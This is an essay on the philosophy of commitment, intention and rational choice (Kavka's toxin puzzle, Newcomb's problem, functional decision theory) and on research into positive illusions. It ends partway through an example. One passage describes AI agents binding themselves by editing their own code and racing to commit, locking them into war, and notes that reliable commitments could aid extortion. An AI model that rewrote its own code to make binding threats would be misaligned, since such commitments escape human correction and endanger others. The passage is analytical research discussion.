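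Gauthier instead applies the test to whole policies. A firm may lose money when it retaliates against a competitor's price cut, yet still be better off than if it had never had a policy of retaliating. By this standard, the shopkeeper who chased a thief on a busy Saturday acted rationally if his policy had saved him more over the years than it had cost. But the test never justifies carrying out what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, because the disaster would outweigh everything the policy had gained. A rational government therefore couldn't sincerely make such a threat, even if doing so would probably prevent a war.

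This view fits ordinary opinion better than Gauthier's earlier one, but it is still open to Parfit's objection. In Parfit's example, a man's policy of ignoring threats once saved his life, so he is better off than if he had never adopted it, even if he now dies by ignoring a threat over a coconut. Gauthier concedes that no account of reasons can guarantee that people who follow it will do best as judged from every point in time.

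### When everyone can commit

A strategic commitment works best when the other side has not made one. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other now has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same time, they crash.

Schelling imagines a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Bargaining there is simple, because whoever makes the first binding offer wins. But suppose people bargain by letter, and an offer binds the sender as soon as he signs it. In the house example, say the seller will accept no less than $15,000. If only the buyer commits, he pays $16,000 and gains $4,000. If only the seller commits, the price is $19,000 and the buyer gains $1,000. If neither commits and they split the difference at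 $17,500, the buyer gains $2,500. If both commit, there is no sale.

The buyer and the seller each do better by signing unless they think there is more than a 60% chance that the other has already signed. If each thinks the chance is 50%, both sign and lose a sale that was worth $5,000 to them together. If instead each signs 60% of the time, neither can gain by behaving differently, but the sale falls through 36% of the time.

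Each also has a reason to sign before thinking the matter through. A buyer who spends a week having the roof inspected may find that the seller's letter has arrived first. If he signs without the inspection, he may commit to paying too much for a house with a bad roof. The value of information theorem doesn't imply that he should wait, because he may lose the chance to commit first while he gets the information.

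People are partly protected from these races because they are bad at binding themselves. Schelling found it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to make such commitments. Most available methods are ambiguous or uncertain, which leaves room to back down.

AI agents may find it easier to bind themselves, perhaps simply by changing their own code. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents that choose entirely by expected consequences would want to commit as early as possible, before they had learnt or thought much. He imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies, but have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. When they meet years later, the commitments they made in ignorance of each other lock them into a war. Kokotajlo isn't certain that this is a big problem, but thinks the stakes are high enough to study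 it. Agents that can read each other's code might also cooperate more easily. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) discusses programs that cooperate only if they can verify that the other program will, which is the kind of assurance the two farmers lacked. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that reliable commitments could also help extortionists, for example by allowing a hacker to guarantee that victims who pay will get their data back. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) proposed a solution to commitment races, but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument.

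## A prize for intending to drink a toxin

Gregory Kavka, who thought that a fully rational and good person might be unable to intend nuclear retaliation, later found the same difficulty in a case without an enemy. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines an eccentric billionaire who shows someone, whom we can call Nora, a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that she knows is reliable will check her intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and she may change her mind once she has it.

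Suppose the illness would be as bad for her as losing $10,000.

| | Drinks | Does not drink |
|---|---|---|
| Intends at midnight to drink | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Does not intend to drink | −$10,000 | $0 |

At first Nora hopes to get the million without the illness. But if at midnight she is planning to change her mind in the morning, she doesn't intend to drink, and the scanner will detect that. So she decides she really will drink the toxin, since $990,000 is well worth a day in bed. Then she realizes that by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and that in both cases she will be $10,000 better off if she doesn't drink it.

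### Reasons to intend and reasons to drink

In Kavka's explanation, an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for acting, which are features of the act or its consequences that the person values. If it were an inner command, Nora could just give herself the order at midnight. By tomorrow afternoon, drinking can no longer affect the money, so she will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. She can work this out tonight, so if she is rational, she expects not to drink, and she can't intend to do something she is sure she won't do. She gets nothing, although she would gladly have been ill for a day in return for a million dollars.

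The money gives her a reason to have the intention, but no reason to drink. Kavka compares intention with belief. A person can't believe whatever she likes, because her evidence limits her beliefs, and her reasons for acting limit her intentions in the same way. He leaves open whether forming the intention is impossible or just extremely difficult.

The billionaire's terms forbid commitment devices, which would otherwise solve the problem. Nora can't hire a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink, or sign a contract that would then give everything she owns to a political party she hates. The terms also forbid hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. A promise to herself would help only if she were one of the rare people who never release themselves from such promises.

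A false belief could also make Nora rich. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) suggests that many people might be superstitious enough to fear a jinx if they took the money and didn't drink. Someone with this fear would expect to drink, so she could intend to, and she would end up with $990,000. Nora knows that the fear is groundless, so she can't simply decide to be superstitious, and she gets nothing.

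### Carrying out a plan because it was a good one

Edward McClennen, like Gauthier, rejects Kavka's assumption about rational action. On his view, which he calls resolute choice, a rational person carries out plans that she did well to adopt, even if another act would serve her better at the time. If Nora accepts this view, she will think tomorrow that she ought to drink because drinking is part of a good plan. She knows this tonight, so she can form the intention and collect the money. Gauthier's later test for commitments gives the same result, because drinking leaves her with $990,000 and she would have had nothing without the plan.

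Resolute choice also works for ordinary temptation. Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, describes someone who enjoys wine with dinner but wants to work afterwards. Before dinner she prefers to have one glass, but halfway through she would rather have a second, just this once. If she always acts on her preference at the time, she will drink two glasses every night and do no work, whereas if she is resolute she will stop at one. On the standard theory a rule can only be a maxim, but McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, argues more generally that people who treat rules as real constraints on their choices can do better.

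The problem with resolute choice is that it treats the toxin and the wine alike, even though refusing the second glass gets the diner a productive evening and drinking the toxin gets Nora nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers widely agree that a sensible theory will tell people to resist temptation in cases like the diner's, but they disagree about whether it can be rational to drink the toxin. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, rejects two arguments that drinking the toxin is rational if intending to drink it is. One treats the intention as a promise to oneself, and the other is Gauthier's.

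McClennen can reply that resolute people get the money. But they get it because they were disposed to drink, and Parfit's objection to Gauthier applies here too: a disposition can be worth having even if some of the acts it leads to are irrational.

People's success in resisting temptation may not be much evidence for resolute choice either. The philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman give the example of someone who takes a break from an important memo to surf the web. One more second online never makes the difference, but enough extra seconds will leave the memo unfinished. She has to stop early enough to finish it, but she doesn't need to have planned when. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, people can often resist temptation rationally without being resolute.

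### Whether she would regret it

Michael Bratman looks for a rule that supports the diner's plan but not Nora's. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), he begins with why people make plans. They have too little time and attention to keep starting from scratch, and they can't organize their lives unless they can predict what they will do. Plans wouldn't help if people dropped them at every change of mood, so Bratman gives them some weight. But he thinks always sticking to a plan, even when another act now seems better, would be a kind of "policy worship".

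Bratman therefore adds a condition about regret, which Holton (2009) divides into two parts in *Strength of Will*. A person should keep to her plan against her present preference if she would be glad at the end that she had kept to it and would regret abandoning it. The diner meets both parts of the condition, but Nora meets neither. If she drinks the toxin, she will spend a day in pain for nothing, since the money was already hers. If she pours it away, she will keep the money, stay healthy and have nothing to regret.

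Bratman also holds that people shouldn't form an intention if they believe they should rationally abandon it when the time comes. So Nora can't rationally intend to drink, and she goes without the money, as Kavka said.

The condition about regret gives plausible answers in both cases, but Richard Holton has a counterexample. Yuri loves both Tonia and Lara, and vows lifelong commitment to whichever of them he is with. He keeps breaking these vows, and nobody trusts him any more. He would clearly do better to commit to either woman and stay with her. But if he is contented by nature, he won't regret the outcome even if he breaks his vow, and if he is discontented, he will regret it even if he keeps his vow. Either way he fails one part of the condition, although it would be rational for him to keep his vow.

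Bratman has another argument for the one-glass rule that doesn't depend on regret. He argues that a general policy organizes a person's life over many years, so it has a better claim to represent what she stands for than a wish to make an exception tonight. This argument might help Yuri if he adopted a lasting policy, but not Nora, whose intention concerns a single afternoon.

### Leaving the question closed

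Holton thinks the important question is whether to reconsider at all. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, a review of Holton's book of the same name, Ginet explains that Holton takes a resolution to be an intention combined with a second intention not to abandon the first when the expected temptation comes. Temptation often changes people's judgement as well as their desires. By the time the bottle reaches her, the diner may think a second glass would be best tonight, and if she reconsidered, she might reasonably decide to have it. But she can be rational not to reconsider. People generally do well if they have a habit of not reconsidering their resolutions until they learn something new.

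Two sensible habits conflict in the toxin case. People should reconsider a resolution when their reason for making it no longer applies, and by the afternoon Nora already has the money. But they should not reconsider just because of a temptation they foresaw, and she foresaw this one. Holton is sure she should give up the plan if she reconsiders it, but finds it harder to say whether she should reconsider. Some of his remarks suggest that she should, because offers like the billionaire's are so rare that nobody needs a habit for handling them.

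Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that Nora will ever receive such an offer. A habit that would win her $990,000 then has an expected value of 99 cents. If it also made her carry out even a few plans in ordinary life that she no longer had reason to follow, she would be better off without it.

Holton's view requires a change to Bratman's principle that people should not form intentions they believe they should later abandon. The diner knows that she might reasonably give up her resolution if she reconsidered it over dinner, so a strict reading of the principle would forbid the resolution. Holton argues that people should avoid only those intentions that they believe they should both reconsider and give up.

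Ginet thinks Holton has still not explained why the diner may form her resolution and Nora may not, and proposes an explanation. Before dinner, the diner thinks the change of mind she expects would be a mistake, so she hopes she won't reconsider. Nora thinks the change she expects would be correct, because leaving the toxin alone tomorrow is the right thing to do given what she values and knows tonight.

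This is the clearest difference between the two cases, but it doesn't remove Nora's difficulty. Tonight she has good reason to wish she were someone who wouldn't reconsider, because only such a person can win the money. But she has no reason to want to drink the toxin after she has won.

### A driver stranded in the desert

Parfit (1984) describes a more realistic case of the same kind in *Reasons and Persons*. A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and he stops the only other driver. He has no money with him, but he promises a large reward if the stranger takes him home. He can't lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying will be worse for him once he is home, so he knows that he won't pay. The stranger can tell, and the man spends the night in the desert.

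Deciding to keep his promise would get him home, but Parfit argues that he can't decide to do what he knows he won't do. Nora faces the same obstacle at midnight, but most people find it much easier to see why the driver should pay than why Nora should drink. He would be paying someone who had helped him, and if he cared even a little about fairness, he would have an ordinary reason to keep his word. He is also free to use a commitment device, such as handing over his watch as security.

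The stranded driver is a harder case for Bratman than the toxin. If the driver cares only about himself, he will be glad at the end to have kept his money and won't regret breaking his promise. On Bratman's condition, he then has no reason to stick to his plan to pay, so he stays in the desert. A resolute driver would get home, and few people would call him irrational for paying.

### Newcomb's problem

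In the cases of Nora and the driver, the reward depends on what someone else can tell about a person's future act. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, has the same feature. A player can take an opaque box alone or take it along with a transparent box that contains $1,000. Yesterday, a predictor put $1 million in the opaque box if she expected the player to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

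| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) supposes that the predictor has been right 90% of the time. People who take one box can then expect 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, while people who take both can expect 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. One-boxers get more on average whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

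Evidential decision theory, which weighs outcomes by how likely they are given that one performs the act, therefore recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory counts only what the act would cause. It recommends taking both boxes, because the player's choice can't change what the predictor did yesterday and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever is in the opaque box.

A player who accepts evidential decision theory can easily form the intention to take one box, because her choice is strong evidence that the million is there, and she thinks that is a good reason to take it. Nora has no such reason to drink, because she can see her bank balance by the afternoon and would learn nothing new about the money by drinking. Kavka's character looks for evidence that earlier winners all drank the toxin, but a private investigator discovers that nobody has had the offer before.

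Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which is closer to Nora's position. A player who can see $1 million in one box and $1,000 in the other gains no evidence by leaving the $1,000 behind, so both theories recommend taking everything. But a good predictor foresees this, so players who follow either theory usually see only the $1,000.

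### Why the rational are not rich

People who take one box in the original problem can taunt those who take both by asking, "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expresses the same idea in his slogan that rational agents should win.

Gibbard and Harper replied in 1978 that if someone who predicts people's choices well pays them for being irrational, irrational people will get rich. David Lewis agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that the million was reserved for the irrational. In *Riches and Rationality*, Chloe, who takes both boxes, makes this reply to Erica, who takes one. She thinks comparing their winnings is unfair because Erica had a million dollars in front of her and Chloe didn't. Erica would have been $1,000 richer if she had taken both boxes.

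Lewis also considered whether two-boxers could use the same taunt against one-boxers, with a predictor who rewards people for choosing irrationally by the evidential standard. He concluded that they couldn't. If the predictor convincingly announces a reward for people whom she expects to make a certain choice, making that choice becomes good evidence of having the reward, so it is now rational by that standard. But the version with transparent boxes gives two-boxers a different answer, because followers of evidential decision theory also end up poorer there than people who would leave $1,000 lying in plain view.

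As a general claim, the slogan is false. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* describes a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone above a minimal level of rationality. No theory of rationality could help people win there. Defenders can restrict the slogan to cases where the reward depends on what people choose or would choose, not on how they reason. This excludes the demon, who punishes people for thinking rationally, but keeps Newcomb's problem, where the predictor pays anyone she expects to take one box, whatever their reasons.

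This restriction is sensible, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Erica compares how well people with different habits of choice usually do, while Chloe compares what one person would get from each act, given what is already in the boxes. Each is right about her own comparison, but they disagree about which one matters for rational choice. *Richness and rationality* (2018) also concludes that the argument from riches can't decide whether causal decision theory is correct.

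### Choosing how to decide

Much of the disagreement disappears if the choice is between ways of deciding. Suppose someone is programming a machine to play Newcomb's game, and the predictor will inspect the program before filling the opaque box. Average winnings would be $900,000 for a machine that takes one box and $101,000 for a machine that takes both. Even a causal decision theorist should build the machine that takes one box, because the program will affect what the predictor puts in the opaque box. Likewise, if Nora could take a pill tonight that would make her carry out any plan worth adopting, and the billionaire allowed it, she should take it.

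However, if the predictor filled the box before anyone thought of building the machine, no program can affect what is in it. On causal decision theory, the programmer should then build a machine that takes both boxes, but on evidential decision theory, a machine that takes only one box may still be better.

As Parfit understands the standard theory, it implies that the driver, like the farmer, should become trustworthy if he can. If he stays as he is and spends the night in the desert, he can't blame the theory, just as a patient who refuses to move to a healthier climate can't blame the doctor who advised it.

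Parfit gives the example of Kate, a writer with such a disposition. Her strongest desire is to write the best books she can. This desire makes her enjoy her work, but it also makes her work until she collapses and becomes depressed. Kate thinks that only happiness matters to how well her life goes, so she believes that she acts irrationally when she overworks. But she could reliably stop only by caring less about her books, and then she would find her work boring and be less happy overall. She thinks keeping the desire is worth occasionally acting irrationally. Parfit thinks she needn't consider herself irrational, since it would be irrational for her to change.

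Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, applies the programmer's question at the moment of choice. A person who follows it treats her decision as the output of a procedure and asks which output would have the best results wherever the procedure has an influence, including in the calculations of anyone who predicts her by working through it. She takes one box even if she can see the million, and she pays the driver who brought her home. The main objection is that the theory can require a disastrous act for the sake of a benefit that is no longer available. The philosopher William MacAskill describes a person who must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100, and the left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that she can see. A predictor who makes one mistake in a trillion trillion put the bomb there after predicting that she would take the right-hand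 box. Functional decision theory requires her to take the left-hand box and die. Defenders reply that people who would do this almost never find a bomb. That is a good reason to want the disposition beforehand, but this person has already found the bomb and can save her life by paying $100.

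## Seeing oneself as better than one is

A groundless fear of a jinx would have made Nora rich, but only because a billionaire had made her a very odd offer. Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown (1988) argued in *Illusion and Well-Being* that false beliefs help most people in ordinary life. They thought mentally healthy people typically have three positive illusions, which are views of oneself or one's future that are more favourable than the facts support. Such people think too highly of themselves, overestimate their control over events, and expect too much of the future. Psychologists at the time generally held the opposite view, that a mentally healthy person sees herself as she is.

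Much research suggested that such illusions are common. Most people rated themselves above average on a wide range of traits and abilities, including driving. Students who took part in a group task rated themselves more favourably on qualities such as warmth and friendliness than observers rated them. People thought they had more control over dice when they threw the dice themselves. They also thought they were more likely than their peers to like their first job or have a gifted child, and less likely to fall ill.

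Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Most drivers could be better than average if a few terrible ones pull the average down, although most can't be better than the median driver. Even if a group as a whole is too optimistic, we can't tell from that which of its members are wrong. *Looking on the (B)right Side of Life* points out that some people really are more likely than others to have good things happen to them.

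Taylor and Brown also argued that illusions make people happier, help them care about others, and make them more productive, partly because confident people persist longer at difficult tasks. They acknowledged that the evidence on happiness was mostly correlational: happy people tended to have these illusions, but the illusions might not be why they were happy. One exception was a 1982 experiment in which McFarland and Ross arranged for people to succeed or fail at a task, then led some to attribute the result to themselves and others to attribute it to the task. People felt better after a success if they took the credit, and less bad after a failure if they blamed the task. A flattering explanation can therefore improve someone's mood, at least briefly.

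The psychologists Randall Colvin and Jack Block attacked the theory in 1994. Taylor and Brown replied in *Positive Illusions and Well Being Revisited* (1994) that their critics had concentrated on three pages about how common illusions are and neglected the later pages about whether the illusions do any good.

### Sadder but wiser

Taylor and Brown also pointed to people who seemed to lack these illusions. In 1979 Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson gave students a button that might or might not influence whether a light came on. According to the LessWrong post *Moderately more than you wanted to know*, depressed students judged their influence fairly accurately, while other students tended to overestimate theirs. Psychologists call this depressive realism. If it holds generally, illusions may protect people from depression, but depression might equally remove the illusions.

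Depressed students may have done well because they collected better evidence, not because they were better at weighing it. Suppose the light comes on in 75% of trials, whatever a student does. A student who presses the button in 90 of 100 trials sees the light after about 68 presses, but has only ten trials without a press for comparison. A student who presses in 50 trials sees the light about 38 times after pressing and about 38 times without pressing, so she can easily tell that the button does nothing. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* and *Illusions of causality* attribute at least part of the effect to this difference, because depressed people tend to be more passive and press less often.

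Pessimism can also look like accuracy, because someone who always gives a low estimate of her control will be right whenever she has none. *Depressive realism and clinical depression* reports that depressed patients were no more logical than other people in judging their control, and were consistently more negative.

In *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022), Dev, Moore and colleagues repeated the button task with 246 online workers and 134 students, using improved measures of bias and a plan registered in advance. They found no evidence that symptoms of depression were related to illusions of control or overconfidence.

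*Depression and accuracy of judgment* (Yeung, Lam and Chan, 2026), the largest review so far, pooled 151 samples with 33,043 participants. Depressed people were slightly less accurate overall, by 0.09 standard deviations. An earlier meta-analysis of 75 studies found a similarly small effect in the opposite direction. The results varied by task. Depressed people were more likely to have the advantage in judging how much control they had and in complex analytical tasks, such as spotting liars in videos (Asia Research News, *Lingnan University joint study shows that a depressive mood may encourage sound judgment*). They tended to do worse at reading other people's emotions, especially if their depression was severe. Studies that didn't mention depressive realism were more likely to find that depressed people were less accurate, so researchers' expectations may have influenced some of the results.

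Forecasts of everyday events allow a more direct test, because researchers can compare them with what happens. Dolan (2026), in *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias*, describes a study by Joseph Maffly-Kipp and colleagues of 372 adults with either very high or very low depressive symptoms. Participants estimated the chance that each of 40 common events, such as receiving a gift or getting a headache, would happen to them in the next month, and later reported which ones had. Those with severe symptoms underestimated how often good things would happen, and those with few symptoms overestimated it. *Biased belief priors versus biased belief updating*, a smaller study of 66 people, found that participants with more depressive symptoms expected others to choose them as teammates less often, and that their actual popularity did not explain these low expectations.

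So depressed people are not generally more realistic, but this doesn't refute Taylor and Brown's main claim. In Maffly-Kipp's study, the people with few symptoms did have an illusion, as the theory predicts. But a comparison between optimists and pessimists can't show whether they would have felt worse without it.

### The same self-rating, different abilities

To find out whether illusions help, researchers have to distinguish an inflated view of oneself from one that is merely favourable. Suppose Clara and Dan both rate their reasoning at 8 out of 10. A test puts Clara at 8 and Dan at 4, so Clara is right and Dan thinks much too well of himself. Eva and Finn both rate themselves at 4, but Eva scores 8 and Finn scores 4. Suppose also that a person's happiness depends only on the self-rating:

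| | Self-rating | Test score | Difference | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Dan | 8 | 4 | +4 | 8 |
| Eva | 4 | 8 | −4 | 4 |
| Finn | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Dan is exactly as happy as Clara, although only she is right about herself. Yet a researcher who compares the differences with happiness will find a correlation of 0.71, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The self-rating is part of the difference, so whatever goes with a high self-rating will seem to go with overestimation.

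Another common method is to predict each person's self-rating from their test score and count the remainder as overestimation. In this example the test scores don't help predict the self-ratings, so the remainder is just how far each self-rating is above or below the average of 6. This remainder correlates perfectly with happiness, which makes the method even more misleading here than subtraction.

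Humberg, Dufner and colleagues, in *Enhanced versus simply positive*, proposed a solution, which they explain further in *Why Condition-Based Regression Analysis (CRA) is Indeed a Valid Test* (2018). They keep the self-rating and the test score separate and fit an equation of the form

*H* = *a* + *bS* + *cT*,

where *H* is happiness, *S* is the self-rating and *T* is the test score. They count overestimation as beneficial only if *b* is positive and *c* is negative. A positive *b* means that if two people are equally able, the one with the higher opinion of herself is happier. A negative *c* means that if two people have the same opinion of themselves, the less able one is happier, so Dan would have to be happier than Clara. In the table *b* is 1 and *c* is 0, and the method correctly finds no benefit from overestimation. (Klaus Fiedler argued in 2021 that it can go wrong with certain patterns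 of data. Humberg and colleagues, in *The true role that suppressor effects play in condition-based regression analysis*, reject this.)

Questionnaires can produce a correlation in another way. Some people choose high numbers whenever a question is about something desirable, and others stay near the middle of the scale. The first group will give themselves higher ratings for cleverness and happiness than the second, even if the two groups are equally clever and happy.

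### What the pooled studies found

*Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues, 2018) pooled results from 299 samples with 126,916 participants to study self-enhancement, the tendency to hold unrealistically positive views of oneself. It examined how self-enhancement relates to personal adjustment (life satisfaction, mood and freedom from depression) and to how other people see the person.

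| Measure of personal adjustment | Studies | Participants | Relationship with self-enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's own reports | 237 | 117,141 | 0.18 |
| Reports by others | 29 | 4,760 | 0.12 |
| Later adjustment, allowing for adjustment at the start | 10 | 1,432 | 0.14 |

These relationships are small but consistent. A correlation of 0.18 means that self-enhancement accounts for about 3% of the variation in how well adjusted people say they are. Dufner and colleagues found similar results for men and women, for people of different ages and for American and East Asian samples. The correlation was no higher, at 0.16, among people facing hardships such as illness or unemployment, although Taylor and Brown had suggested that illusions may be especially useful to people under threat.

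Reports by others avoid the bias from people who rate themselves highly on everything, but they can create the opposite bias. In a few studies, friends rated both a person's abilities and her happiness. A friend who likes her will probably rate both highly. The friend's high rating of her abilities makes her own rating look less inflated, so low self-enhancement appears to go with happiness. In three studies with this fault, the correlation between self-enhancement and happiness was −0.17. Dufner and colleagues excluded these studies from the figure in the table.

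The social results were mixed. Strangers tended to like self-enhancers, but people who had known them for a long time liked them no more than they liked other people. People who overrated qualities such as their competence and dominance came across as more assertive and capable, but also less warm and moral. Those who overrated their warmth and morality seemed warmer to others.

The most important limitation is that most of the studies measured self-enhancement only by what people said about themselves, using questionnaires about narcissism, for example, or about how often people claim to behave perfectly. Someone who scores high may have an inflated view of herself, or she may really be unusually capable or well behaved. Dufner and colleagues therefore looked separately at 25 studies that compared self-ratings with a test or with other people's ratings. The correlation with adjustment was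 0.20, and they concluded that self-enhancement, not real ability, explains the link. But as the example of Clara and Dan shows, such a comparison can produce a correlation even if adjustment depends only on how favourably people see themselves, whether or not they are right.

### A critic and 458 families

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack argues on his blog, Replication Index, that the evidence for beneficial illusions is spurious, because nearly all of it compares people's ratings of themselves with other ratings of themselves. He also doubts most of the studies in which other people rated the participants. In one of these, a study of 124 participants by Delroy Paulhus, self-enhancement had a correlation of 0.36 with how well adjusted participants seemed to strangers who had just met them, but this correlation fell to −0.11 later in the study.

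The defenders' best-known study of this kind, *Portrait of the self-enhancer* (Taylor, Lerner and colleagues, 2003), used several measures of self-enhancement and several judges of mental health. It reports that self-enhancers were mentally healthier and made a better impression on others. Schimmack objects that the study had only 92 participants, that friends rated just 55 of them, and that no measure of self-enhancement correlated significantly with the friends' ratings of mental health.

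Schimmack and Hyunji Kim tested the theory with 458 students and both of their parents. Each family member rated their own well-being and that of the other two. People who rated themselves highly on every desirable trait also said they were happier. But they scored no higher on the part of the well-being ratings that all three family members agreed on, whether they were students, mothers or fathers.

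Schimmack's conclusion that there is no scientific evidence for Taylor and Brown's theory seems too strong. Parents can miss much of what their children feel, so a real but private benefit might not show up in the ratings a family agrees on. Mental health experts also rated self-enhancers as better adjusted in six studies with 681 participants, with a correlation of 0.25. Still, Schimmack's results make it hard to be confident that the benefit reflects more than how people fill in questionnaires.

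### Six answers to the same question

Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019), in *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, tested six hypotheses against one another. The four people in the earlier table illustrate how they differ:

| Hypothesis | Who should be best adjusted |
|---|---|
| A favourable self-view helps | Clara and Dan |
| A favourable self-view harms | Eva and Finn |
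| Overestimating oneself helps | Dan |
| Overestimating oneself harms | Eva |
| Accuracy helps | Clara and Finn |
| Slight overestimation is best | None of the four, but someone who scores 4 and says 5 |

The last hypothesis comes from Baumeister (1989), who called the ideal amount of distortion the "optimal margin of illusion". He thought that people who see things as only slightly better than they are can enjoy their illusions without the risks that come with serious mistakes.

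The researchers used data from five studies with 2,823 participants, whose views of their own reasoning or vocabulary they could compare with test results. A favourable self-view, accurate or not, was the best predictor of most of the six measures of personal and social adjustment. A few results suggested that overestimation had effects of its own, but the evidence generally went against both the view that accuracy is best and Baumeister's view that slight overestimation is. Joyce He and Stéphane Côté of the University of Toronto tested five rival views, including these two, at about the same time. The Varsity's *Self insight is not as important as your teachers have said* (2019) reports that their results did not support the existing theories.

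Reasoning and vocabulary suit such a test because their questions have right answers, but they may not matter much to how people feel about themselves. Someone who overestimates how much her friends like her might gain more from the error, or lose more when she finds out.

### Eighteen years of forecasts about money

People usually find out if they were wrong about next year's finances, which may not be true of mistakes about their vocabulary. *Neither an Optimist Nor a Pessimist Be* (De Meza and Dawson, 2021) used a British survey in which interviewers questioned the same people every year from 1991 to 2009. Each year people said whether they expected to be better off financially, worse off or about the same in a year's time, and how their finances compared with a year earlier. The researchers scored "better" as +1, "the same" as 0 and "worse" as −1, and averaged the forecasts and the outcomes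 for the 1,601 people who took part in all 18 rounds.

They then compared the well-being of people who had the same outcomes but different forecasts, adjusting for income, age, education and other circumstances. Life satisfaction was 21.8% lower for the most pessimistic people than for realists, and 13.5% lower for the most optimistic. The most pessimistic also scored 37.2% higher than realists on a psychological distress questionnaire, and the most optimistic scored 11.8% higher.

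These percentages describe extreme cases, such as a man who expects to be better off every year although his finances show no overall change. Milder optimism did much less harm. By the paper's estimates, someone who expected an improvement in half of the years and no change in the others would be only about 0.13 points less satisfied with life than a realist on a seven-point scale, and no more distressed. Well-being was highest among people who were very slightly too optimistic, as Baumeister would have predicted, but they were only about 0.01 points more satisfied with life than realists.

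The study doesn't prove that mistaken forecasts make people unhappy. De Meza and Dawson give reasons to doubt that happiness caused the forecasts. If feeling good made people optimistic, the most optimistic should have been the happiest, but they weren't. People's forecasts also didn't become more accurate when their well-being improved. But a third factor, such as an unstable job, could make someone both unhappy and bad at predicting her income. The researchers also compared people with the same outcomes, so they would have missed any benefit to optimists whose optimism led them to earn more.

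Disappointment may explain part of the result. *The asymmetric effect of expectations on subjective well-being* (2015), which draws on the same British survey, reports that people's well-being falls sharply when things turn out worse than they expected. But disappointment can't explain why pessimists were even less satisfied than optimists, since pessimists should have had more pleasant surprises. De Meza and Dawson suggest that the pessimists' dread may have outweighed their relief, and that people who expect too much or too little make worse plans.

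### What Dan gains from his mistake

The experiment by McFarland and Ross and the studies that followed people over time give some evidence that thinking well of oneself makes people feel better. There is much less evidence that overrating oneself adds any further benefit. People whose high opinion of themselves is accurate seem to do about as well as those who overrate themselves.

But Dan might still be worse off if he learnt the truth. Unlike Clara, he can rate himself at 8 only by being wrong. If the high self-rating makes him happy, an accurate one would leave him no happier than Finn. Humberg and colleagues test whether Dan is happier than Clara, which depends on *c*. Whether he is happier than he would be with an accurate view of himself depends on *b*, provided that the self-rating is the cause. Joachim Krueger, Patrick Heck and Jens Asendorpf wrote in 2017 that most researchers had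 meant *b* when they discussed the effect of self-enhancement. Humberg and colleagues doubt this, but whatever researchers meant, *b* determines whether Dan benefits from overrating himself.

Dan may also be able to think well of himself without making a mistake. Taylor and Brown observed that people treat the things they are bad at as less important. If Dan comes to care more about being a good friend than about reasoning, he can accept his test score and still think well of himself.

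His false belief can also harm him if he acts on it. Suppose it gives him 3 units of happiness, but he would lose 30 if it led him into a career that he wasn't able enough to succeed in. He is then better off with the belief only if the chance of this is below 10%. The chance is practically zero for a retired man who likes to think he is good at chess, but it may be much higher for a student choosing a degree.

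*How Well Do People Know Themselves* (Max Planck Institute, 2026) summarizes a study in which a panel of 17 psychologists similarly agreed that more self-knowledge isn't always better, because knowing one's faults can be distressing. They also agreed that a slightly flattering view of oneself may sometimes be healthier than an accurate one, but warned that evidence is lacking in some areas. Isabel Thielmann, who led the study, nevertheless thinks that people generally benefit from knowing their relative strengths and weaknesses, since many decisions, such as choosing a job, depend on them.

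## Confidence and placebos: beliefs that change the result

Dan's high opinion of his reasoning may make him happier, but it doesn't raise his test score. Other beliefs can change the outcome they are about. The American philosopher William James, in *The Sentiment of Rationality*, imagines being stuck while climbing in the Alps, with a terrible leap as his only escape. He has never made such a leap, so he has no evidence that he can. If he feels sure of himself, his confidence steadies his feet and he gets across. If he is afraid, he hesitates until he is exhausted and trembling, then jumps in despair and falls. *Self-Verifying Beliefs* reprints the passage as an example of a belief that helps make itself true.

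### The calibrated climber and the certain one

Suppose a climber's chance of landing safely is 0.3 plus 0.6 times his credence that he will. If he is sure he will fall, his chance is 0.3, and if he is certain he will land safely, it is 0.9. The only calibrated credence is 0.75, because 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.75.

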